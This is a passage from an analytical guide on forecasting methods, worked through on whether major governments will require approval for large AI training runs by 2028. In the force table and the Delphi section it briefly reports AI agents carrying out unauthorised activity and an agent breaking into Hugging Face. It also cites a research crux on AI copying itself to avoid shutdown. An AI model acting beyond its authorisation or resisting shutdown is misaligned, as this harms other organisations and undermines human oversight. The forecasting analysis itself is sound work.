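The triangle shows where a force comes from, which Lewin's two lists do not, but its users easily confuse a force's source with its direction. Business participants in Inayatullah's workshops have renamed the push "the enabler" and the weight "the barrier". In an example from UNDP, concern about climate change is the push, renewable energy is the pull, and resistance from fossil fuel companies is the weight. Each source has the expected direction here because the triangle describes a single hoped-for outcome.

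Feared images are an exception to this pattern, because the same fear can lead one person to support a rule and another to oppose it. Wahab and colleagues count these images as pulls, along with hopes. A legislator who pictures an AI system that nobody can switch off may want an authority to inspect every large training run in advance. A developer who pictures the same system may decide to build it before a less careful rival does, and so oppose anything that causes delay. The analyst should therefore note who holds each image and what it leads them to do.

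An inherited weight can also make a change easier. Inayatullah describes a large museum that wanted the public to help design its exhibits. Part of the weight was internal, because the plan threatened the role of the museum's expert curators. One scenario, the "Mixed Museum", left some exhibits to the curators and opened others to the public, so the museum could keep using the expertise it had inherited. Similarly, a country with experienced AI inspectors would find it easier to introduce an approval rule.

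A force's direction is whether it raises or lowers the event's probability now, and its source suggests how the force may change. Analysts can track a trend with data. An image of the future may spread within days of a shocking incident. Inherited law usually changes slowly, though a president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

### The forces on the approval rule

The table lists both attributes for eight forces, based on evidence available in early December 2026. To judge a force's strength, the analyst imagines that it disappears and asks how much the rule's prospects would change. The ratings are rough and only illustrative.

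| Force | Source | Direction | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between the US and China | Push | Away | In November the US widened its licensing of chip exports and remote computing, as Dechert explains | Strong |
| Voters' concern about AI | Push | Toward | In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote | Medium |
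| Incidents involving AI agents | Push | Toward | OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times | Weak |
| Fear of losing control of AI | Pull | Toward | Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed statements supporting the Sanders–Casar bill, as Cappelletti reports | Medium |
| Fear that a less careful rival will be first | Pull | Away | The heads of several AI companies have justified their haste this way, as Tan observes | Medium |
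| Hope of an understanding between the US and China | Pull | Toward | The two governments are discussing a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint | Weak |
| US policy against mandatory licensing | Weight | Away | Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard | Strong |
| Existing EU duties for AI developers | Weight | Toward | Providers of general-purpose models must already keep technical documentation, as Legal 500 explains | Weak |

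Some of this evidence bears on the rule only indirectly. The chip licences mainly restrict foreign customers, so we can only infer that rivalry with China also makes the US reluctant to slow its own developers, although Trump's opposition to controls on AI supports that inference. Going by The Standard's report, the executive order concerns the release of models and does not mention their training. Still, an administration that refuses to license finished models is unlikely to require permission to train new ones. Trump will still be president at the deadline unless he leaves office early, because the next term begins in January 2029. Congress could pass a law that overrides the order, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto.

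The duties the EU places on AI developers could make the event more or less likely. Officials already deal with developers' documentation, so they would have less to set up if they also had to approve training runs. But legislators have just had to postpone some of their existing rules and may not want to add another.

Most of the evidence comes from the US, and no row describes a force specific to the UK. This is a serious gap because the focal event occurs if any one of the four jurisdictions adopts the rule. A strong force against it in Washington does not cancel a strong force for it in London or Brussels, and an American exit poll does not help predict what the Chinese government will do. The analyst should next draw a triangle for each jurisdiction.

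### What the case studies support

The review by Wahab and colleagues covers work with the triangle from 2003 to 2024. Wahab is the technical director of Metafuture.org, a think tank where Inayatullah is a researcher, so the review is not fully independent, though it includes a good deal of criticism.

The case studies best support the claim that the triangle helps people start talking about the future. More than 50 people from government, universities and community groups took part in a workshop on a 50-year strategy for Melbourne's sewerage. In Malaysia, researchers used the triangle to structure interviews about women cyclists, and found that hopes for safer roads conflicted with the city's car-centred design. A workshop on a Malaysian university in 2041 revealed a gap between what participants wanted and how the organisation worked.

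These results concern how people worked together. The review found only limited evidence on whether marginalised participants influenced the final outcomes, and it recommends studies that follow projects over time. It judges the method by criteria such as participation, learning and effects on policy, not forecast accuracy. The case studies therefore support using the triangle to collect forces, but they give little reason to trust the strengths that a group assigns to those forces.

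Wahab and colleagues argue that the triangle is static, depends on how the facilitator frames the discussion, and reduces complicated causes to three categories. They also warn of "foresight theatre", in which an organisation fills the corners with familiar ideas and treats the exercise as complete.

To add depth, they recommend combining the triangle with causal layered analysis, another of Inayatullah's methods. It examines a problem at four levels: the headline, the system behind it, the worldview that supports the system, and the metaphor people use to make sense of it. For the approval rule, the headline might be an AI agent's break-in at another company, and the system might be that developers test their own models. The worldview may be that inventors should not need permission, and the metaphor may be a race. Someone who thinks of AI development as a race will tend to see inspection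 as lost time, while someone who compares it to building a bridge may see inspection as part of the work.

The static picture is a particular problem for AI. Inayatullah accepts that the triangle does not deal with emerging issues and that its pull consists of today's images of the future, so he leaves disruptions to a later step. Because the technology can change within months, the analyst should at least date every row and repeat the exercise regularly.

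Cheng and Sul tried to make the triangle less dependent on a few participants by using posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They collected 2,421 posts from 2021 that contained the phrase "smart home experience", and had 2,071 left after removing advertisements. They selected 446 common nouns from these posts, mapped which words appeared together, and used the results to build three scenarios for 2050. The sample is far larger than any workshop group, but the method has its own biases. "Smart home" and "experience" appeared together in 1,891 posts, as expected from a search for those words. Cheng and Sul were also looking for weak signals, meaning early signs of possible change, but they kept only nouns that appeared more than 27 times, which would have excluded a new idea that only a few people had mentioned.

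### Are these forces in the physical sense?

The words push, pull and weight suggest a comparison with mechanics. In October 2025 Mullan published an online essay, *Reading Futures with a Variational Lens*, which Wahab and colleagues cite as an example of reading the triangle as a system of forces, energies and dissipation (energy lost through something like friction). In physics, a variational principle identifies which of the possible paths a system will follow, often the one that minimizes some quantity. Light, for example, usually takes the quickest route between two points. If societies behaved similarly, an analyst who knew all the forces could in principle work out where they would lead.

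Inayatullah replied in an online comment that he never intended the triangle to be mechanistic or purely Newtonian. According to Wahab and colleagues' summary of his reply, attraction comes from chaos theory, weight from the study of long historical patterns, and inner and outer forces from spiritual traditions. His 2023 article also relates the corners to three qualities in Tantric thought: the pure, the changeable and the restrictive.

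This explains what Inayatullah meant, but a mechanical reading could be useful even if he did not intend one. Chaos theory does not rule it out either, since a double pendulum is chaotic and still obeys Newton's laws. A more serious difficulty is that the forces on the map, unlike physical forces, share no unit. Anyone who knows a cart's mass and the forces on it can add up the forces and calculate the cart's acceleration, but an analyst cannot add an exit poll to an executive order. People also respond to what they learn about the forces. If a ministry publishes a map that names voters' concern as the main force toward the rule, developers may spend more on changing voters' minds.

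### Why the list does not give a probability

Adding up the forces in the table does not give a reliable probability, because the result depends on how the analyst divides them into rows. Suppose a strong force counts 3, a medium one 2 and a weak one 1. The five forces toward the rule then total 7 and the three forces away from it total 8, so the rule gets 7 of the 15 points, or 47%. But competition between the US and China overlaps with the fear that a less careful rival will be first. If the analyst merges these two rows into one strong force, the rule gets 7 of 13 points, or 54%, and now looks more likely than not. The experts in the worked example gave the rule 20%.

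The scores also lack a starting probability. An analyst who thinks governments very rarely adopt such rules might start at 5%, and another might start at 30%. They could agree on every row and still reach very different probabilities. The forces also may not simply add up. While a president is ready to veto the rule, growing concern among voters may have almost no effect in the US until it produces a two-thirds majority in Congress, when it could be decisive. Timing matters too, since a force that takes five years to work has no effect on whether an event happens by a 2028 deadline.

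The experts' 20% should already reflect the forces they knew about. Raising the figure because voters are worried would count that worry twice. A force can justify a new figure if it has grown or weakened since the experts answered, or if they had overlooked it. The analyst can therefore use the table to choose questions for the experts, such as how likely the rule would be if Trump withdrew the executive order, or if the talks with China led to a written agreement.

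## Setting a baseline from trends and bending it with events

The map of forces shows which trends affect the approval rule, but not how far they may go before the end of 2028. Trend impact analysis helps estimate that by extending a measured trend and adjusting it for possible events.

The method needs a quantity with a historical trend. The approval rule has none, because on any given day it is either in force or not. The analyst can instead study quantities that underlie the forces, such as the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Rapid growth in that difficulty might alarm legislators into adopting the rule, which might then slow the growth.

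### How the method works

Forecasters developed trend impact analysis in the late 1970s because their usual methods ignored surprises, according to Mills and Bishop (2000), in *Applied Futurism*, a study note for actuaries. By 2000 its users included the US Federal Aviation Administration, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a company that forecast drug markets. The work has five steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to past data and extend it to the date of interest.
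2. Ask a panel of experts for events that could move the quantity far from this curve. Each event should be plausible, and people should be able to check later whether it happened.
3. Ask the panel for each event's probability by several dates, the delay before it has any effect, and the size and timing of both its largest effect and its lasting effect.
4. Multiply each effect by its probability, add up the results, and adjust the curve. This gives the expected curve, which is an average over all the possible outcomes.
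5. Let a computer simulate the period thousands of times, deciding at random in each run which events occur. The spread of the runs shows the range of outcomes.

Mills and Bishop describe an event with a 15% chance of happening by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. It has no effect for two years, raises the quantity by 15% after five years, and leaves it 5% below the baseline from the tenth year on. If the event happened in 2005, the quantity would stay on the baseline until 2007, peak in 2010 and settle at its lower level in 2015.

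The expected curve can hide these effects. In the 25% of runs where the event happens before 2010, it has reached its lasting effect of −5% by 2020, which contributes 0.25 × −5%, or −1.25%. In runs where it happens later, the effect may still be near its peak. If the remaining 25% is spread evenly over the 2010s and the effect changes linearly between the stated points, these later runs contribute about +1.19%. The two contributions nearly cancel, so the expected curve for 2020 is almost exactly on the baseline, even though the event has happened in half of the runs.

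The method assumes that the past curve is the right baseline and that experts can identify the events that would break it and estimate their size. Mills and Bishop concede that the list of events is certainly incomplete and that experts may misjudge the probabilities, timing and effects. They still consider the method more realistic than extending a trend with no events.

Some evidence supports starting from a trend. A retrospective study by Mullins, hosted by Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts against what happened. Forecasts based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and every method did better than uninformed guessing. But the analyst still has to decide which part of the past to fit.

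### Three baselines for the same measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known curves of AI progress. The curve tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

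To measure the horizon, METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

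METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d days, its value after t days is:

H(t) = 320 minutes × 2^(t/d)

An analyst estimating the value for November 2027 can find support for three different doubling times. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months (close to 207 days) since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original plot. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

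Two years of growth from 320 minutes gives about 61 hours at the slowest of these rates, 341 hours with a four-month doubling time, and 1,570 hours at the fastest. For a person working 40 hours a week, the range runs from a week and a half to nine months. The choice of fit therefore makes a 25-fold difference before the analyst adds any events.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so past data can't show where growth will level off, if it ever does. Choosing an exponential also doesn't settle the doubling time, since all three baselines are exponential.

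### Adding a six-month halt

Suppose the panel lists one event, a halt in which the horizon stops growing for six months and then resumes at its old pace. The panel gives it a probability of 0.2, and the analyst assumes that any halt begins and ends within the two years. These figures are illustrative. In the four-month case, the halted path has 18 months of growth, or 4.5 doublings instead of 6, and reaches about 121 hours. The mean is:

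0.8 × 341 + 0.2 × 121 ≈ 297 hours

| Doubling time | No halt | Six-month halt | Mean if the halt has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 61 hours | 33 hours | 56 hours |
| Four months | 341 hours | 121 hours | 297 hours |
| 89 days | 1,570 hours | 379 hours | 1,332 hours |

In the four-month case, four-fifths of the runs end at 341 hours and the rest at 121, so none ends at the mean of 297. Uninterrupted growth with a doubling time of 4.1 months instead of 4 would also reach 297 hours, so someone who saw only the mean would picture slightly slower progress and no halt. A scenario has to describe events that could happen together, and here a halt either occurs or does not, so the writer should start from the two separate paths.

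The median does not show the halt either. Only a fifth of the runs contain one, so the median stays at 341 hours, as do the upper and lower quartiles, which Mills and Bishop list among the usual results. To show the halt, the analyst would have to report the lowest tenth of the runs or list both paths.

The events of 2026 show how hard it is to predict which event will matter and how large its effect will be. A panel that met in November 2025 might have listed a government order or a chip shortage but missed the security incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September. The panel might also have overestimated the effect of a pause. Even if every developer had stopped training for two weeks, this would have lowered the four-month baseline by only about 8%.

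### A trend that changes pace

The horizon's doubling time had already shortened before the analyst's starting date. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A trend fitted to a long period averages over this change and may underestimate future growth. If the analyst fits only recent data, the trend rests on few models and may reflect a temporary burst.

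Knowing what caused the change would help the analyst choose. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time developers released reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

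*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, so the slowdown had not clearly arrived by then, though the prediction also covers 2027.

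METR's newest figures on the pace of AI progress come from an 11-week study of Anthropic. They use the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

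Whether that is a new trend depends partly on which models the analyst includes. With public models alone, the data could show a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, its more powerful model, followed by growth at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that this was a valid reading but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well.

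These readings describe much the same past year but lead to different baselines. dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the acceleration was only a jump, the next year should add about 15 points. A jump combined with faster growth would add about 25, and a lasting change in pace would add 29.

The change at Anthropic may also be larger than the change across the field. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, while Epoch estimated 14 since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, but neither is evidence that progress across the field has doubled. Applying Anthropic's rate to every developer would mean assuming that the others will catch up with its methods.

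### A measure that reaches its ceiling

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had been using, and all three baselines for November 2027 are far above that limit. Most of the tasks behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the larger set in *Time Horizon 1.1* contained few tasks that the newest models failed.

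To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. When the model solves nearly all of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends heavily on a few results. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models of the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen the estimated horizon considerably.

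In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The slowest baseline would not have reached 16 hours until about October, so it was probably too low. But the 16-hour figure is a lower bound near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so it can't be used to choose between the other two baselines. METR's next readings, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, did not settle the question because METR did not consider them robust.

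In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Models still did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what METR can measure, but an analyst who combines new results with old ones should first check that METR measured both on the same tasks.

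Ordinary benchmarks, which report the share of questions a model gets right, have an even lower ceiling. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. If the best score rises from 20% to 50% to 80% in successive years, a straight line predicts 110% for the following year. A curve that levels off at 100% avoids this impossible score, but it flattens because the test has few questions left that the models get wrong, and the models may still be improving.

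Gregory Lewis raises a deeper objection in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it does not show how much better, because a small step in the score can correspond to a large gain in ability or to almost none. If so, an analyst can use benchmarks to rank models but should be wary of calculating a growth rate from them. Time horizons were an attempt to solve this by using a unit people understand.

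### Data that change after the forecast

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the starting value of 320 minutes fell by the full 20%, the four-month baseline would end at 273 hours instead of 341. The correction could also lengthen the estimated doubling time, because it affected recent models more than older ones.

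ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* depend on METR's estimates of human working time. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at a task, but some people failed and some tasks had no successful attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

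Even a 10% error in the doubling time matters over two years, because it compounds. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 542 hours for November 2027, while 4.4 months gives 234 hours. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time by more than 10%.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through much of this easier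 range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fit that includes those years may exaggerate how quickly they could progress afterwards.

### From tests to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks from its own research. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even the slowest baseline implies a 50% success rate by October on tasks of about 16 hours, but OpenAI's agents were still just under 50% on tasks of two to four hours.

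Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extend METR's curve badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. METR attributes part of the gap to its tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, because staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, success rates roughly doubled or better within seven months, so both sources show rapid progress, though from very different starting levels.

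Many forecasts could share an error because they extend the same curve. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Two forecasts that extend METR's curve therefore provide less evidence than two independent ones. The same applies to survey answers from experts who had already studied the graph.

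For the approval rule, the analyst also has to consider which measure would influence legislators. Few members of Congress will follow a time horizon, but they may notice when AI takes over work in their districts or breaks into another company's systems. OpenAI's success rates are a closer measure of AI taking over work than METR's tests are, but neither measures break-ins.

### People respond to the trend

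A baseline of technical progress also doesn't predict how people will react to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička objects to scenarios that extend technical and economic trends while taking today's attitudes to AI for granted.

Jedlička concentrates on two examples. In a scenario by Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In one by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions gradually stop serving people as AI takes over work and decisions. Both include feedback between different parts of society, but according to Jedlička, this feedback only makes the harm worse. He argues that people would also organise against what was happening.

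People may respond to a development before it arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to surpass them soon could start a political conflict while the systems are still well short of that. A published baseline can contribute, since a legislator who sees the 1,570-hour curve may support an approval rule that later makes the curve wrong.

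Jedlička identifies a missing cause but does not estimate how strong it is. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since American voters were concerned about AI but their concern had not produced an approval rule by early December. Officials who see the same curve and fear a foreign rival could also speed up their own country's developers.

Trend impact analysis can include such reactions if the analyst lets an event's probability depend on the trend. Suppose growth at the 89-day rate alarms people so much that the chance of a six-month halt rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The mean for November 2027 then falls from 1,332 hours to 975. Half of the runs end at 379 hours, close to the 341 hours of the uninterrupted four-month path. Such a reaction can make very different technical trends produce similar results, though the writer would need a very different story for each.

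### Steadier inputs

The assumption of a stable trend is easier to defend for AI's inputs than for its outputs. The RAND report argues that some inputs help predict the future. Computing power depends on the economics of hardware, investment reflects the judgement of people risking their own money, and scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have shown some regularity.

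METR's study of Anthropic partly supports this. METR was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in its training compute, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. An analyst who tracked only training compute would have had little reason to revise that baseline, but would have missed a near doubling in the pace of progress.

Other inputs have changed abruptly. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used agents that would cost an outside customer $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. According to the Russian report, the agents' work for each day a researcher worked had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. If AI systems become a main source of research labour, past trends in training compute will be less useful for predicting the next model. Investment can also fall suddenly if investors lose confidence.

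A compute baseline is still useful for the approval rule. The analyst can use it to estimate the size of the largest training run on public record at the end of 2027 and check whether the thresholds in current bills would cover a run that large. To judge how alarmed legislators might be by then, the analyst needs a measure of what the models can do, and should keep all three doubling times until newer data rule some out.

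## Collecting expert judgements

So far the worked example has taken its experts' figures as given: 0.20 for the approval rule, 0.25 for a serious accident, and 0.50 for the rule after an accident. Analysts cannot estimate these figures from past data, because governments have hardly ever required permission for a computation. They have to ask people instead, and how they ask can change the answers as much as whom they ask.

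### Four questions for the panel

A panel on the approval rule needs to answer four questions:

1. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, the US, China, the EU or the UK will have in force a binding rule that the largest AI training runs need a public authority's prior approval?
2. What is the probability that an AI accident will cause more than a billion dollars of damage before the end of 2027?
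3. If such an accident happens by then, what is the probability of the rule?
4. If no such accident happens by then, what is the probability of the rule?

The analyst attaches the list of borderline cases to the first question and, for the second, tells the panel whose damage estimate will count. Asking all four questions helps experts notice contradictions in their answers. Experts should also give a reason for each number, because the scenario writers will need the reasons more than the numbers.

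### The Delphi method

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. A facilitator sends questions to experts, who answer separately and explain their answers. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the anonymized reasons. The experts may revise their figures, and the process usually ends after two to four rounds.

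Suppose seven experts first give the approval rule probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60, with a median of 0.15. The expert at 0.60 argues that the EU could add approvals to an existing law. The expert at 0.02 replies that any such duty would apply only after a long transition. In the second round, the experts give 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, with a median of 0.20.

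Anonymity keeps the panel from following its most senior or most talkative member and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But answers may converge because people feel uneasy about being far from the median. A narrower range is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the facilitator should check whether those who moved gave a new reason. The facilitator also has a good deal of power, since experts see only summaries of one another's arguments.

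The rounds can take months, which is a serious drawback when the subject is AI. A panel that ran from June to August 2026 would have answered its first round before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and its last round afterwards. The facilitator could not easily tell whether the experts had responded to each other or to the news.

### Forecasting tournaments

Experts in a Delphi study are not rewarded for being right. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock collected checkable forecasts from many experts and waited for the results. According to Harford, he reported in 2005 that the experts had been about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. He later identified a small group of people who did much better, whom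 he called superforecasters.

A tournament scores forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives the approval rule a probability of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the rule comes into force and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not.

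The Brier score gives people a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.2 but reports q, the expected score is:

0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²

The expected score is lowest at q = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. A forecaster who reported 0 to sound decisive would expect a score of 0.20, and one who reported 0.5 to play safe would expect 0.25.

Tournaments thus discourage both vague claims and exaggeration. Their main drawback is delay. If someone forecasts that there will be no approval rule by the end of 2028, organisers cannot score the forecast until then, which is too late to help a ministry prepare. They can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, but this helps only if people who are accurate on those questions are also accurate on the later ones.

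The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was partly a test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

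After months of debate, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, reports that the continued disagreement puzzled the organisers, because participants had a reason to persuade each other and had exchanged millions of words.

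The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. It found that all the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were close to zero. Identifying the best short-term forecasters would therefore have given an analyst almost no help in choosing which estimate of extinction risk to use.

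### Why debate changed so little

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

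Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even this small drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

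The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the median pair of opponents' disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most cruxes mattered to only one side. Those of the worried participants concerned how research on controlling AI would go, while those of the sceptics concerned whether lethal technologies would appear or a real system would seek power in harmful ways.

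Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found that experts on the economy disagreed mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and less about how quickly it would arrive.

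A panel on the approval rule may well divide in the same way. Two experts could expect the same AI systems in 2028 and still disagree about whether Congress would act. Another briefing on AI capabilities would not bring them closer. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so their study can't show how common each view is.

### Conditional questions

Conditional questions, such as the third and fourth on the panel's list, help a ministry find out what might raise or lower the probability.

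In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop that combined conditional forecasts with scenarios. The organisers began with four possible states of the world in 2030:

- Society has capped AI at about the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit.
- A single superintelligent system belongs to an international organisation under shared global governance.
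- Companies have handed more and more decisions to competing AI systems, and the human population is falling without most people knowing it.
- A company has secretly used AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct.

Participants listed developments that would lead toward each state, ranked them, and chose policies that might affect the most important ones. They then forecast how likely a policy was if some development occurred, and how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy. For example, they estimated a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own software if there were no restrictions on how such agents could call the underlying models, and a 67% chance if there were. They put the chance of such restrictions by 2027 at only 7%.

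The closest result to the approval rule concerns US limits on the computing power used in training. Participants estimated a 10% chance of such limits by 2025, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. If the 10% was their overall forecast, the catastrophe multiplied the odds by 3.9, almost the same as the factor of 4 in the worked example. But a disaster counted as moderate if it led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, which is a much looser condition than a billion-dollar accident. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

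Even a good conditional forecast does not show that one event causes another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A weak economy after its victory would not show that voting for the party harmed the economy.

Fast progress in AI could have the same effect on the approval rule, because it might make accidents more likely and also alarm legislators directly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and an accident has a probability of 0.40 with fast progress and 0.10 with slow progress. Suppose also that the rule has a probability of 0.35 with fast progress and 0.05 with slow progress, whether or not there is an accident. An accident would still be a sign of fast progress, so the probability of the rule would be:

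after an accident: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29

without an accident: 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17

The accident appears to raise the probability from 0.17 to 0.29, although it has no effect. To discover this, the analyst would have to ask about the accident separately for fast and slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks many of its questions about AI's effects this way. This makes the questionnaire longer, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, and ten conditions give 1,024. Most of these cases will never occur, so nobody can score the forecasts about them.

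### How wording moves answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. The RAND report attributes the gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but 69 years is a long delay for machines that already do everything better than humans. The answers are also unstable. Compared with a survey from the year before, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. According to Convergence Analysis, the researchers who ran the newer survey warned that even its combined answers were not a reliable guide.

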